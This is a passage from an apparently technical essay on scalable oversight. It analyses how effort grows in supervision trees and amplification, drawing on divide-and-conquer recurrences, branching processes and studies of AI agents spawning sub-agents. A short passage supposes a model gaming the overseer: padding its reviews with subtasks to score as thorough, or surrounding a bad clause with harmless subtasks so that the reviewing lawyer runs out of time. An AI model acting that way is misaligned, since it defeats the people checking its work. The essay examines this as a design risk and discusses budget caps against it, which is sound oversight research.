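Comparing hours makes sense only if both methods give a usable answer. Some of the clearest evidence on this comes from language models, where the cost is the price of running the model.

Zhang and colleagues gave long inputs to OpenAI's 2025 model GPT-5, either directly or through a system that lets the model write code to split the input and call a smaller model on the pieces. On the pairwise task, reading directly was cheapest, at an average of $0.16 per question, but scored only 0.1 out of 100. One level of splitting cost $0.33 and scored 58, and allowing up to three levels cost $0.39 and scored 76. On the task with linear growth, splitting once tripled the cost, from $0.14 to $0.43, and raised the score from 44 to 56, so it is much less clear that splitting was worth the extra money there.

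In another of their tests, with up to 11 million tokens of documents, splitting cost $0.99 per question, while they estimate that reading everything once would have cost $1.50 to $2.75 even with the smaller model. Models in such tests used what they already knew to narrow the search before calling the smaller model. The saving therefore came from leaving documents unread, which is fine for a question whose answer lies in a few of them but risky for a review that must find every defect.

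Splitting can also lower the score of a model that already does well reading the input directly. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026) repeats part of this work with other models on the linear task. Kimi K2 scored 86.6% when it read the input directly, 60% with one level of splitting and 55% with two. DeepSeek v3.2 scored zero when it read the input directly, 42.1% with one level and 33.7% with two.

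According to *Recursive Decomposition with Dependencies for Generic Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning* (2025), splitting a task improves accuracy only if dividing it and merging the answers are together easier than solving it whole. This is because the tree's expected accuracy is the product of the accuracies of the division, the merging and each subanswer. If somebody divides a task correctly 90% of the time and merges correctly 90% of the time, the result is right at most 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9), even with perfect subanswers. An overseer who is right 85% of the time without a tree would be less accurate using this one.

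A tree can meet this condition without meeting the break-even rule, and vice versa. When no single person can take in a task, direct checking has an accuracy close to zero, so the tree only has to fit within the hours available for checking. For a 160-page contract that a good lawyer can read in a day, the tree has to compare well with direct checking on both hours and accuracy.

### Does coordination use up the savings?

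So far we have assumed that the overseer's instructions always reach the right person and are understood. In *Coordination as a Scarce Resource*, John Wentworth argues that coordinating people is one of the tightest limits on what an economy can produce. His main evidence is that people who coordinate others for a living, such as entrepreneurs, managers, investment bankers and property developers, tend to earn a lot, and those who solve more complicated coordination problems tend to earn more.

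One of Wentworth's examples looks like a supervision tree. When the United States invaded Grenada in the 1980s, the army occupied one side of the island and the marines the other, and their radios were incompatible. An army officer who needed to reach a marine counterpart had to walk to a pay phone and call through Fort Bragg, in the United States. Two leaves of a tree are in a similar position. If one lawyer learns something about clause 5, the lawyer with clause 90 hears of it only if everyone along the way, up to a node they share and back down, thinks it worth passing on.

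Applied to supervision trees, the objection is that problems can rarely be divided cleanly and that people misunderstand subtasks even when the instructions are detailed. Teams in real firms cope by constantly explaining things to each other until each member understands much of the whole project, which a tree of short, isolated jobs doesn't allow.

High pay shows that good coordinators are scarce, but it doesn't show that coordination takes up most of the hours, and T(n) counts hours. The effect of coordination on the growth of T(n) depends on how the effort changes with the size of the task. If each handover of a subtask took a fixed ten minutes of explaining and catching up, the 20 handovers in the supply agreement's 21-node tree would raise its total from ten and a half hours to nearly 14 (computed). That is a substantial increase, but a larger tree would also have about one handover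 per node, so the exponent would stay the same.

*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) gives a similar example for AI agents. One agent doing three steps of 100 tokens each uses 300 tokens. If three specialists do one step each, the two handovers each add 45 tokens for messages and reconstructing the context, which raises the total to 390. The extra 30% is wasted unless a specialist contributes new observations or abilities. The paper also cites tests on a planning benchmark, PlanCraft, in which every arrangement of several agents did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. Those tasks were strictly sequential, which makes them poorly suited to splitting. A review whose parts are independent should suffer less.

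Coordination changes the exponent only if the work of coordinating grows faster than the number of nodes. If everyone has to consult everyone else, a team of 100 has 4,950 pairs, the same as the contract of 100 clauses. The coordination objection is then largely the same problem as the clause example, because the lawyers need to talk to each other to the extent that their clauses interact.

Christiano and colleagues give several reasons why copies of a model should be easier to coordinate than people. The copies can work one after another, so they can handle tasks that are hard to do in parallel. They also have no careers or conflicting preferences to manage, because they are trained only to solve the problem they are given. This last point answers only part of the objection, because people with the same goal can still lack the information they need. In Wentworth's example of a car dealership,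 the marketing department advertises particular cars and the sales staff don't know which ones, although nobody is hiding anything.

Copies of one model have another advantage over a workforce. A good procedure for writing subtasks and reporting doubts might take weeks to develop, but a developer can then use it at every node, whereas a firm has to teach it to each new employee. This weakens the comparison with human organisations as an objection to amplification, but it doesn't help a company that staffs its tree with people.

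Christiano and colleagues accept that splitting a problem can be much less efficient than considering it as a whole. They require only that splitting help at all, and this is the reply that matters most for the break-even rule. If ten agents together do "10% better" than one, their improved answers are still useful for training the next version of the model.

This is a good answer if models do the subtasks, because the waste is mostly computing time and the overseer spends time only on coordinating the copies at a single node. It does not help if people do the subtasks, since a company that hired ten reviewers instead of one would pay about ten times as much for a review that was 10% better.

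## What happens when the parts are unequal or do not shrink by a constant factor?

Every tree so far has split its tasks into equal parts, but real documents rarely divide evenly. The liability section of a supply agreement may be three times as long as the termination section, and a question about liability may need pages from all over the agreement. The master theorem allows only one shrink factor, so it doesn't cover unequal parts. The Akra–Bazzi method handles them as long as each part is a fixed fraction of the task.

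### The Akra–Bazzi method

Suppose that every split creates a₁ parts that each keep a fraction b₁ of the task, a₂ parts that each keep a fraction b₂, and so on. (These b's are fractions, so a part a quarter of the size has b = ¼, where the shrink factor was 4.) The recurrence becomes

T(n) = a₁ T(b₁n) + a₂ T(b₂n) + … + f(n)

To see how fast the tree grows, ignore the local cost for a moment and guess that T(n) = n^p. A part that keeps a fraction b of the task then takes b^p times as much effort as the whole, so the guess works exactly when

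a₁b₁^p + a₂b₂^p + … = 1

When the parts are equal, p is the critical exponent from before. Offner explains why exactly one p of zero or more always works. At p = 0, the left side is the number of parts, which is at least one. Every fraction is below 1, so as p rises, the left side falls steadily towards zero and equals 1 exactly once.

The local cost then comes back in through an integral:

T(n) = Θ( n^p × (1 + ∫₁ⁿ f(u)/u^(p+1) du) )

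The 1 in the brackets stands for the work at the leaves, and the integral for the work above them. A task of size n contains roughly (n/u)^p subtasks of size about u, each requiring f(u) work. The integral adds up this work over all sizes between a leaf and the root.

*Notes on Better Master Theorems for Divide-and-Conquer Recurrences* (Leighton, 1996) gives the conditions. There must be a fixed number of constants a and b, with each a above 0 and each b strictly between 0 and 1. The effort for any task below some fixed size must lie between two positive constants. The function f must not change by more than a constant factor between the size of a task and the size of its parts. Ordinary functions such as n² log n meet this last condition, but 2ⁿ does not, and neither does Ganchev's example, in which the local work alternates between n² and n³.

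The result dates from 1996, when Akra and Bazzi submitted it for publication, but part of it is older. Kao found the equation for p in 1986 while teaching an algorithms course, along with a three-case rule much like the master theorem's (*Multiple-Size Divide-and-Conquer Recurrences*, 1997). Leighton illustrates the integral formula with a task that splits into two parts of size n/4 and three of size n/6, with a local cost of n log n. The fractions add up to 1, so p is 1 and the total cost is n (log n)². *The Akra–Bazzi theorem and the Master theorem* (Eberl, 2026) gives a machine-checked proof of the theorem that follows Leighton's argument.

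If each overseer has limited attention, the effort at each node is bounded, so the integral stays bounded whenever p is above 0 and the total effort grows as n^p.

### Uneven parts that cover everything once

If the parts divide the document without overlap, their fractions add to 1, so p = 1 solves the equation. The effort then grows in proportion to the length of the document, however uneven the splits are.

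Counting the nodes makes this less surprising. If the lawyer always splits a task in two, a tree with 16 leaves has 15 splits, whatever its shape. The 160-page agreement therefore takes 15 splits whether the lawyer halves it until the pieces have ten pages or removes ten pages at a time. With the earlier timings, each split takes 20 minutes and the leaves take 480 minutes in total, so both reviews take 13 hours.

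The constant factor can still suffer. If every split is 90 to 10, many pieces end up much shorter than the lawyer could have handled. The agreement then produces 43 leaves instead of 16 and needs 42 splits, so the review takes 22 hours. (These figures are computed.)

Unequal splits carry a similar penalty when the overseer rereads everything beneath each node, so that f(n) is proportional to n. Roura's *Improved Master Theorems for Divide-and-Conquer Recurrences* gives the leading constant as well as the growth rate for many such cases. By that formula, 90-to-10 splits take about 2.1 times as much effort as halving for very long documents (computed), although both totals grow as n log n.

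Imbalance always lengthens the deepest chain. The chain's length depends only on the fraction of the task that goes to the largest part, because the chain ends once repeated multiplication by that fraction has brought the task down to leaf size. With enough colleagues working in parallel, the computed time from start to finish is less than two hours for the halved agreement and about nine and a half hours for the 90-to-10 tree. Peeling off ten pages at a time takes a computed five and a half hours, since each split has to wait for the result of the one below it. Each extra link also adds a report in which a detail can get lost.

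The fractions don't have to be exact. A lawyer who cuts at the nearest clause boundary will miss the midpoint by a page or two, and Leighton proves that this does not affect the growth rate. Neither do deviations as large as n/(log n)². This limit is nearly as high as possible, because if each half keeps an extra n/log n, the total grows faster than n by some power of log n.

Extra context adds work even when it doesn't change the growth rate. If each half of the agreement comes with two extra pages of context at every split, a 160-page task becomes two of 82 pages, then four of 43, and so on. Getting down to ten pages or fewer takes five levels of splitting instead of four, and the number of leaves doubles from 16 to 32 (computed).

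### Overlap and omission

Overlap that stays at a fixed share of the task does raise the exponent p. If each of two parts keeps 60% of the task, the fractions add up to 1.2 and p is about 1.36. Unequal parts with the same total can raise p further. For example, a question about liability might need 90% of the pages, since almost any promise can give rise to a claim, while a question about payment needs only 30%. In that case, p is about 1.56.

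The table compares these splits with others that cover the document exactly once or leave some of it out. All the figures are calculations that assume a bounded local cost. The last column gives the number of splits on the longest chain when the task is 1,000 times the size of a leaf.

| Fractions kept | Sum | Exponent p | Effort if the task is 10 times larger | Longest chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
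| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1.0 | 1 | × 10 | 10 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 1.0 | 1 | × 10 | 66 |
| 0.6 and 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.36 | × 23 | 14 |
| 0.9 and 0.3 | 1.2 | 1.56 | × 37 | 66 |
| 0.4 and 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.76 | × 5.7 | 8 |
| 0.7 and 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.67 | × 4.7 | 20 |

Imbalance thus increases the effort when the parts overlap and reduces it when they leave material out. When p is above 1, the curve x^p gets steeper as x grows, so enlarging one part adds more to the sum than shrinking the other by the same amount removes. For example, two parts of 0.6 each contribute 0.5 to the equation at p = 1.36. Moving 0.3 from one to the other raises the larger contribution by 0.37 and lowers the smaller one by 0.30. The sum is now above 1, so p has to rise to bring it back down. When p is below 1, the curve flattens as x grows, and the same move lowers the sum. For two parts of 0.4, it adds 0.26 and removes 0.32, so p has to fall.

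This affects the comparison with direct checking. If the effort of direct checking grows as n^k, the tree grows more slowly exactly when p is below k. The break-even rule a < b^k therefore becomes

a₁b₁^k + a₂b₂^k + … < 1

With k = 1.5, two parts of 0.6 give 0.93, so the tree takes less effort than direct checking once the task is large enough. Parts of 0.9 and 0.3 give 1.02, so the tree eventually takes more. Both trees repeat the same amount of material at each split, so the difference comes from how evenly they divide the task. In the contract example, the lawyer would do better to break up the large liability question than to trim the small one about payment.

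The exponents in the last two rows are lower because a fifth of the material is left out at every split, which again needs a good reason. *Divide-and-Conquer Algorithms* (Chowdhury, 2023) includes a standard algorithm that has one. The algorithm finds the number at a given rank in an unsorted list, such as the 500th smallest. It cuts the list into blocks of five, takes the middle value of each block, and calls itself to find the middle of those values. It then divides the whole list around that number and continues only on the side that must contain the answer. The two recursive calls cover a fifth and at most about seven tenths of the list, so p is about 0.84. The algorithm can discard the rest because a comparison has proved that the answer isn't there, whereas a lawyer who skips a fifth of an agreement usually only expects that it contains nothing important.

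### Parts that shrink by subtraction

These results require the size of each part to be a fixed fraction of the task it was split from. If each split instead produces two parts that are smaller than the original task by only a fixed amount, the total effort grows exponentially with the size of the task.

The standard example is the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with a stack of n discs of different sizes on one of three posts. The player moves one disc at a time and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. To move the whole stack, the player has to move the top n − 1 discs out of the way, move the largest disc, and then put the n − 1 discs back on top of it. This gives

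T(n) = 2T(n − 1) + 1

with T(1) = 1, and the solution is 2ⁿ − 1. At one move per second, 64 discs would take more than half a trillion years. Abel, Chapman and Demaine (2024), in *Recurrences*, explain the difference through the shape of the tree. Dividing the size at each split gives a number of levels that grows only with log n. Subtracting from it gives about n levels, and with two parts at each split, the number of nodes doubles at every level.

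The amount of work at each node matters far less. Merge sort does up to n − 1 comparisons at each node, while the Hanoi method makes only one move, yet merge sort takes at most 321 comparisons to sort 64 items. MIT's *Recurrences* (2010), a textbook chapter, also changes the extra work at each node of the Hanoi puzzle from 1 to n and finds that the total only doubles. The chapter's rule of thumb is that shrinking the subproblems speeds up an algorithm far more than reducing the work per call.

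A legal review can have this structure too. Suppose a court might strike out any of 20 doubtful clauses, and the lawyer wants to know whether the agreement is acceptable in every combination. The lawyer could assume that the first clause stands and review the other 19, then assume that it falls and review them again. Repeating this for every clause produces more than a million scenarios, and a 21st clause would double the number. If the first ten clauses have no bearing on the last ten, the lawyer can review the two groups separately, with 1,024 scenarios each. This cuts the total from 1,048,576 to 2,048 (computed), which reduces the work far more than reviewing each scenario more efficiently could.

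Splitting by subtraction does not cause exponential growth when only one of the parts is large. Splitting ten pages off an agreement at a time, for example, takes linear total effort because each ten-page part is a single leaf. Conversely, shrinking the parts by a constant factor helps little when that factor is close to 1. If two parts each keep 99% of the task, total effort grows as about the 69th power of the task's size (computed), which is polynomial but still too fast to be practical.

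### The five tasks from the amplification experiments

These rules can be tested on decompositions that researchers have used. Christiano and colleagues tried amplification on five toy problems, using a hand-written program to split the questions. Training needed only one level of splitting at a time, and they remark that expanding the splits into complete trees would not be efficient for any of the five. The recurrences show why, and the reasons differ by task.

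*Permutation powering* comes closest to the textbook pattern. A permutation σ rearranges 64 items, and the task is to find σ^k(x), the place where item x ends up after k rearrangements. The program finds where x ends up after half of the rearrangements, then where that item ends up after the same number again. If k is odd, it applies σ once more. Each split produces two parts of half the size and adds a bounded amount of local work, so the tree grows linearly with k. For k = 63, there are 31 questions to split and 63 single applications of σ (computed). Following x directly through all 63 rearrangements would take the same 63 look-ups, so the full tree saves none. It doesn't save waiting time either, because the second half of each question starts from the answer to the first. The steps must therefore be done in sequence through the whole tree, even though it is only a few levels deep.

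In *wildcard search*, a function assigns −1, 0 or 1 to every string of six binary digits. The task is to sum the function's values over all strings that match a pattern such as 0\*\*1\*\*, where each asterisk can be either digit. The program replaces the first asterisk with 0, then with 1, and adds the two answers. If we measure the task's size by the number of asterisks, w, this is the Towers of Hanoi recurrence, and the tree has 2^(w+1) − 1 nodes. If we measure it by the number of matching strings, M = 2^w, each split halves the task, and the same tree has 2M − 1 nodes, which is linear in M. With six asterisks, there are 64 matching strings and 127 nodes.

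Which description is more useful depends on what direct checking would involve. Reading the value of every matching string takes effort proportional to M, and by that standard the tree is not excessively large. But the easiest versions of the task have only eight non-zero values, and the model receives a list of only those values. Anyone who could see the list would just add eight numbers, while the tree has 127 nodes, most of them for strings that contribute nothing (computed).

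*Sequential assignments* have parts of random size. The task lists 64 variables in order. The first eight have given values, and each later one is a function of two variables picked at random from those before it. To find a later variable's value, the program splits the problem into finding the values of the two variables in its definition. One of these may be almost as far along the list as the original and the other may be among the first eight, so the parts are not a fixed fraction of the original problem's size.

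The average size of the tree still has a simple formula. Let m be the number of given variables and S(i) the average number of nodes in the tree for variable i. A given variable needs one node. For every later variable,

S(i) = 1 + 2 × (average of S over the i − 1 earlier variables)

Multiply both sides by i − 1, write down the same equation for variable i + 1, and subtract one from the other. The long sums cancel, leaving

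i × S(i + 1) = (i + 1) × S(i) + 1

Adding i to both sides and dividing by i(i + 1) turns this into

(S(i + 1) + 1)/(i + 1) = (S(i) + 1)/i

The ratio on the right is therefore the same for every variable after the given ones. The first of these, variable m + 1, always depends on two given variables, so its tree has three nodes and the ratio is 4/(m + 1). Hence

S(i) = 4i/(m + 1) − 1

For the last variable, with i = 64 and m = 8, this comes to about 27 nodes. For a variable picked at random from the list, the average is about 13. (Both figures are computed.)

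The linear growth agrees with Roura's theorem for random splits, which replaces the sum in the equation for p with an average over all possible sizes. For two parts of uniformly random size, the equation becomes 2/(p + 1) = 1, so p is 1. Each of the two variables is on average halfway back along the list, so the average sizes of the two parts add up to the size of the whole, much as the parts do when a document splits without overlap.

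Some trees could be far larger than the average of 27. If each variable depended on the two immediately before it, each part would be only one or two variables smaller than the whole, and the tree for the last variable would have about 1.2 trillion nodes (computed). This arrangement is extremely unlikely when the definitions are random, but a person who writes out a long calculation step by step often does use the last two results.

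Uneven random splits also lengthen the deepest chain. *Long and short paths in uniform random recursive dags* (Devroye and Janson, 2009) studies almost the same structure, used there as a model of random circuits, in which each node takes its inputs from random earlier nodes. With two inputs per node, a chain that follows one input at random from node n has about ln n steps. The longest chain from that node has at most about 4.31 ln n steps, and Devroye and Janson believe this bound is exact. Repeated halving would take about 1.44 ln n steps, so the longest chain may be three times as long. In a full tree, many variables are also queried more than once. In a similar model, the number of distinct nodes that node n depends on grows only as √n. Janson (2023) proved this in *The number of descendants in a random directed acyclic graph*, and Burghart (2026) confirmed it for the average by another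 method in *Ancestries in random d-DAGs*.

*Union find* concerns points joined into separate clusters, with one labelled point in each cluster. To find the label for point x, the program splits the task into finding some point y on the path from x to the labelled point and then finding the label of y's cluster. The remaining distance halves if y is about halfway along, but falls by only one step if y is next to x. The decomposition doesn't specify where on the path y must be, so the number of steps could grow with the logarithm of the distance or with the distance itself, not counting the work of finding y.

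*Shortest path*, the task of finding the distance from x to y in a network of one-way links, does not fit any of these recurrences. The program asks for the first point on the shortest path, z, then asks for the distance from z to y and adds one. This part is a split by subtraction. But to find z, the program asks the same question again to get one candidate. It gets a second candidate either by asking the question once more or by picking a random neighbour of x, with equal probability. It then checks whether both candidates are adjacent to x and, if they are, asks for their distances to y to decide which is closer.

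Each question of this kind therefore produces an average of 1.5 full-size copies of itself. The Akra–Bazzi method excludes this case because the fraction kept is 1. Roura mentions that some recurrences with full-size parts are still manageable if there are fewer than one of them on average, since the repetitions then die out. With 1.5, the copies multiply to an average of about 58 after ten levels (computed), and the tree never reaches its leaves.

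The decomposition makes sense only if something other than further splitting can answer the repeated question. In training, the current model answers it. The program keeps the better of two candidates, and the model learns from the result. For each of the five tasks, one such round calls the model three to ten times, even when the complete tree would be infinite.

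## What happens when the number of subtasks varies or the same subtask recurs?

Almost all the trees so far followed a splitting rule fixed in advance. A lawyer checking a contract works less predictably. She asks whether clause 14 caps the supplier's liability, learns that the cap excludes "wilful default", and then has to ask what counts as wilful default. Each answer may raise several more questions or none, so nobody knows the fan-out until the answers come in.

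Agents also tend to split harder tasks into more subtasks. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel*, tested three AI coding agents that can hand parts of a programming task to *sub-agents*, which are further runs of the model with their own instructions. The agents created an average of 6.7 sub-agents on easy tasks, 7.5 on medium ones and 15.8 on hard ones. The link is loose, since a task can be hard because one part needs a lot of work, and that part may not split at all.

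### A tree that grows at random

The simplest model of such a tree is a *branching process*, or Galton–Watson process. Each question produces a random number of subquestions, independently of the other questions and with the same average m. A question that the overseer answers directly produces none.

The root produces m subquestions on average, those produce m² between them, and depth d has m^d. If m is below 1, the levels shrink and the average size of the whole tree, N, is finite. The tree consists of the root and an average of m smaller trees that each grow by the same rules, so N = 1 + mN, which gives

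N = 1/(1 − m)

If m is above 1, the levels grow, and only an outside limit keeps the average finite.

Suppose the lawyer answers 70% of questions directly and splits each of the other 30% into three. Then m is 0.9, and a review has ten nodes on average, which take five hours at half an hour each. If the lawyer splits 33% of questions instead, m is 0.99 and the average rises to 100 nodes, or 50 hours. At a third or more, the average is infinite, and few people could say whether they split 30% or 34% of their questions.

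The table gives computed values. The standard deviations assume that the fan-out follows a Poisson distribution, a common model for random counts.

| Mean fan-out m | Mean nodes, no depth limit | Standard deviation | Mean nodes if the tree stops at depth 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 30 | 8.9 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 995 | 19 |
| 1 | infinite | | 21 |
| 1.1 | infinite | | 64 |
| 1.5 | infinite | | 9,974 |

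*Unraveling Syntax* (2025) finds the same threshold in random grammars, which generate sentences by repeatedly expanding symbols. If a symbol produces one or more copies of itself on average, the expansion "will in expectation never terminate".

The standard deviation matters as much as the average. At m = 0.9 it is three times the mean, because most trees are tiny and a few are huge. About 41% consist of the root alone, and the median tree has two nodes. About 17% have more than the average of ten. These have 46 nodes on average and account for 79% of all the work. A company that budgeted ten nodes for each review would therefore run out in about one review in six. To finish 95% of them, it would have to allow about 43 nodes. (These figures are computed for Poisson fan-out.)

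A short trial can also fail to show that m is above the threshold. At m = 1.1, about 82% of trees still end by themselves, because the first few questions happen to raise no others. The rest grow without limit. The chance that the first ten reviews all end by themselves is about one in seven (computed). If they did, the lawyer might conclude that the method was safe to use without a limit.

### Why task size normally stops the tree

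Most of the earlier trees had a fan-out well above 1 but still ended, because every split made the tasks smaller. A branching process doesn't include task size, so it ends only when the overseer has no more questions to ask.

It is possible to combine the two models. Suppose the fan-out varies at random but every subtask is still b times smaller than the task it came from. The average total then follows

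T(n) = m T(n/b) + f(n)

This is the same recurrence as before with m in place of a, so the master theorem still applies to the average. Individual reviews can differ considerably from that average. If the number of subtasks per split follows a Poisson distribution with mean 4, the standard deviation of the number of leaves levels off at about 58% of the mean as tasks grow (computed).

Which model fits depends on whether the subquestions get smaller. Ten pages are fewer than 40, but a question like "Is this research plan sound?" has no such measure of size, and one of its subquestions may be just as hard. In the comments on paulfchristiano's post about HCH, Vaniver points out that a person who passes every question on unchanged builds an infinite tower that never does any work. Another commenter, Richard Kennaway, suggests preventing this by allowing people to consult the machine only on questions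 that are smaller in some well-ordered sense, meaning that the questions can't keep getting smaller forever.

### Fan-out that grows with the task

Fan-out can also depend on size in a regular way. Suppose a task of size n splits into √n parts of size √n, and the local effort is n:

T(n) = √n T(√n) + n

The master theorem doesn't cover this, because neither the fan-out nor the shrink factor is constant. Dividing both sides by n makes it easy to solve:

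T(n)/n = T(√n)/√n + 1

Every level therefore adds n units of effort, so the total is n times the number of levels. Each split reduces the task size to its square root. A task of size 65,536 shrinks to 256, then 16, 4 and 2, which takes four rounds of splitting, compared with 15 for repeated halving. The number of levels grows as log log n, so the total effort grows as n log log n.

This looks very efficient, but the recurrence is a better model of an algorithm than of a person. Somebody at the root has to read 256 answers, which would take more than 21 hours at five minutes each.

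In a worse case, larger tasks split into more subtasks, but the subtasks don't shrink any faster. If a task of size n splits into log₂ n subtasks of half the size, a task of size 1,024 has ten subtasks, each of which has nine, and so on down to 3,628,800 leaves, compared with 1,024 leaves if every task split in two. Doubling the size of the original task multiplies the number of leaves by 11, and doubling it again multiplies the number by 12 (all figures computed), so the number of leaves grows faster than any fixed power of n.

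### When a model chooses the fan-out

If a model splits the task, its choices determine how much the overseer has to read. Training could encourage it to split too finely. For example, if people reward reviews that look thorough, a longer list of subtasks may score better. A model trying to get a bad clause past the lawyer could also surround it with so many harmless subtasks that the lawyer runs out of time. When m is already 0.9, a 10% increase in fan-out would make the average tree ten times larger.

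Models sometimes split too finely without any such motive. Zhang and colleagues found that Qwen3-Coder tried to make a separate call for everything, making thousands of calls on basic tasks, until the researchers added a warning to its instructions. Its successful runs at labelling and counting entries still used about 500 calls on average. In one run on the pairwise task, it worked out a list of pairs early, then regenerated the answer five times and submitted a different, wrong one.

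The costs were also as uneven as the branching model would suggest. When Zhang and colleagues allowed GPT-5 up to two levels of splitting on the labelling task, the average cost was $1.10 and the standard deviation was $3.25. With one level, the median cost was lower than when the model read its input directly, but a few very long runs made the average cost higher. Those trees had only one level, so variation in the number of calls made from the root, rather than recursion, produced the higher average.

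### Budgets that cap the whole tree

The obvious safeguard, which developers already use, is to limit each node or the depth of the tree. In *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (2026), every sub-agent can create more sub-agents, and a default depth limit of 3 keeps the tree from growing indefinitely. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a survey of the source code of coding agents, describes a similar limit in OpenAI's Codex CLI, where the model decides when to create a sub-agent.

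A depth limit alone is a weak cap, because three levels of splitting with 100 subtasks at each split already give 1,010,101 nodes (computed). A fan-out limit alone can be weaker still. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) analyses programs in which each context makes only a fixed number of nested calls. The depth can grow exponentially with the length of a context, and the number of calls exponentially with the depth, so the whole tree can be very large even when every job is small.

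Even with both limits, the tree can be enormous. A reader asked Christiano what HCH could do with ten levels, ten queries per person and a day of thought each. Such a tree has about 1.1 billion people and uses about three million years of thought (computed). Christiano guessed that it might get from no calculus to general relativity, at least if people could also pass around references to data, and added that most people are less optimistic. The reader doubted it, since a day isn't enough to become fluent in calculus.

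Ought describes a more direct method, which it credits to Christiano's code. The root starts with a budget of n calls. Anyone who asks a subquestion sets aside part of their budget for it and gets back whatever the answer didn't use. Someone with no budget left has to reply at once, even if only to report that the budget ran out.

The cap holds however many subtasks a node creates. A node with budget B uses one unit itself and can hand down at most B − 1. If no subtree uses more than it receives, the whole tree uses at most 1 + (B − 1) = B. A node with a budget of 1 has nothing to hand down, so it stays within its budget, and by induction so does every larger tree. A model that creates needless subtasks only divides the same budget into smaller shares.

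A fixed budget can leave some questions unanswered. The original supply agreement needed 21 nodes, so suppose the lawyer has a budget of 21 units. The root uses one unit and gives five to each of four parts, and each part uses one and has four left for its ten-page pieces. If every split also includes the fifth subtask, for cross-references, the root can give each of its five parts only four units. Each part then has three units left for five leaf questions. The review takes about ten hours instead of 16, but ten of the 25 leaf questions go unanswered (computed). A verdict of "safe to sign" should then come with a list of the unanswered questions.

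When each question leads to a random number of subquestions, with mean m = 0.9, capping every review at ten questions leaves only 17% of reviews unfinished. But those reviews have the most questions, so the cap leaves 62% of all questions unanswered (computed). The average review uses 3.8 of its ten questions, so pooling the budget across many reviews would help, because large reviews could use what small ones leave unused.

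Returning unused budget has the same effect within a single tree, provided the lawyer asks the subquestions one after another. If all the parts start at once, the lawyer has to guess their shares beforehand, and one part may run out while another has budget left over. Saving hours this way therefore means waiting longer for the final answer. Ought also suggests delaying subtasks until somebody needs their answers, which avoids work on details that turn out not to matter.

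Developers can pass down limits on things other than effort. *Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly* (2026) gives a tree of agents a shared budget for the probability of causing harm, because every agent with the authority to act adds another chance of an irreversible mistake.

### Storing answers

Different branches often need the same answer. Vaniver imagines using HCH to try to prove a mathematical conjecture, where copies of a person prove the same lemma (a smaller result used in the main proof) thousands of times because it is useful in many places.

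If people store their answers, later branches can look them up. The tree becomes a graph in which several questions share a subquestion, and the overseer does the work once for each distinct question. The sequential-assignments tree that could reach 1.2 trillion nodes contains only 64 distinct questions.

Looking up an answer still takes time. Suppose 12 of the 16 pieces of the supply agreement depend on what the agreement means by "affiliate", and that working this out takes half an hour and reading the result takes five minutes. Doing both separately for each piece takes seven hours, while working it out once and reading the result 12 times takes an hour and a half (computed).

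Christiano's *alba*, code for a proposed way of training aligned AI, contains a simple version of this. Its "Memoizer" records what an agent does in each situation and asks the agent only when a new situation comes up. Ought explains how to make such records more widely useful with *pointers*, labels that stand for data and that a person can open or leave closed. If the lawyer decides how to check a schedule of deliveries without opening it, the same plan works for every other schedule, whereas a plan written after opening it may fit only that one.

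Context limits how many answers people can reuse. "Is this notice period reasonable?" may have one answer for the buyer and another for the supplier, and either may change if a later clause allows immediate termination. In the earlier tree with a fan-out of 8 and a shrink factor of 4, each leaf-sized piece received 64 judgements on average. Storing answers would reduce the 262,144 leaf judgements to 4,096 if all the judgements on each piece addressed the same question, but would not reduce them at all if each came with a different context that affected the answer.

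Language models have a similar problem at a lower level. A model can normally reuse its stored processing of a passage only if all the text before it is the same. *Spine* (2026), a paper on coding agents, cites earlier work in which agents had to process shared material again because different text came before it. Leaving the context out would allow more reuse, but a reader without it may mistake an invitation to dance for a marriage proposal, as the model did in the book study.

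Records of open questions also help with circular reasoning. Whether clause 5 is enforceable may depend on clause 12, which may depend on clause 5 again. A budget ends this loop only after the money has been wasted. Vaniver suggests passing down the chain of questions asked so far, so that whoever gets clause 5 the second time can see the loop.

### How AI agents split tasks in practice

In everyday use, agents rarely split tasks. He (2026), in *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield*, analysed 7,244 sessions with the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, and only 7.8% of them ever created a sub-agent. When an agent did delegate, it created one sub-agent 74.5% of the time and 1.49 on average, and no sub-agent created another. Each doubling of the accumulated material lowered the odds that an agent would start delegating at that point by about 3%. He concludes that agents delegate early in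 a session, but warns that long sessions without delegation may involve tasks that never needed it.

The trees are flat partly because of how the software is designed. Of the 70 agent projects in *Architectural Design Decisions in AI Agent Harnesses* (2026), 30% had no sub-agents and only 12.9% allowed several levels of recursion. Deeper trees do occur in experiments. In an exploratory run described in *Quine* (2026), an agent had only eight turns to search 1,000 files. It created ten workers, some of which created 25 more between them, making 36 sessions on three levels.

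Li and colleagues saw far more splitting because they chose long tasks and switched on the features that encourage it. On the hardest tasks in LoopsBench, a test of sustained software development, Claude Code created an average of 134 sub-agents per task and Kimi Code 67. Codex averaged no more than three sub-agents active at once. Overall, the agents used 1.4 to 3.3 times as many tokens with sub-agents as without, and usually took longer.

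Wide splits also used up time that the agents needed to combine the results. The most common failure Li and colleagues found was "fan-out budget exhaustion", which accounted for 154 of 804 cases. In one run, Kimi Code had 40 minutes to rebuild a program, and after 17.5 minutes it gave 22 of the program's commands to 20 sub-agents. It then waited for all of them to finish, assuming they had two hours. Only two reported back before the deadline, and the combined program, which no agent had tested, passed 92 of 440 tests.

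These counts measure model runs, not hours of a person's time, and they are hard to convert into m. In any finished tree, every node except the root is a subtask of another node, so the average fan-out over all nodes is just below 1. For the 36 sessions in *Quine*, it is 35/36. If we leave out the bottom level, whose workers created no subtasks, the average is 35/11, or about 3.2. The first average would suggest a tree that ends by itself, and the second would suggest one that grows without limit. To tell which is right, developers would need to know whether the workers at the bottom stopped because they had finished or because something prevented them from splitting further.

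## How much do overseer mistakes add to the cost?

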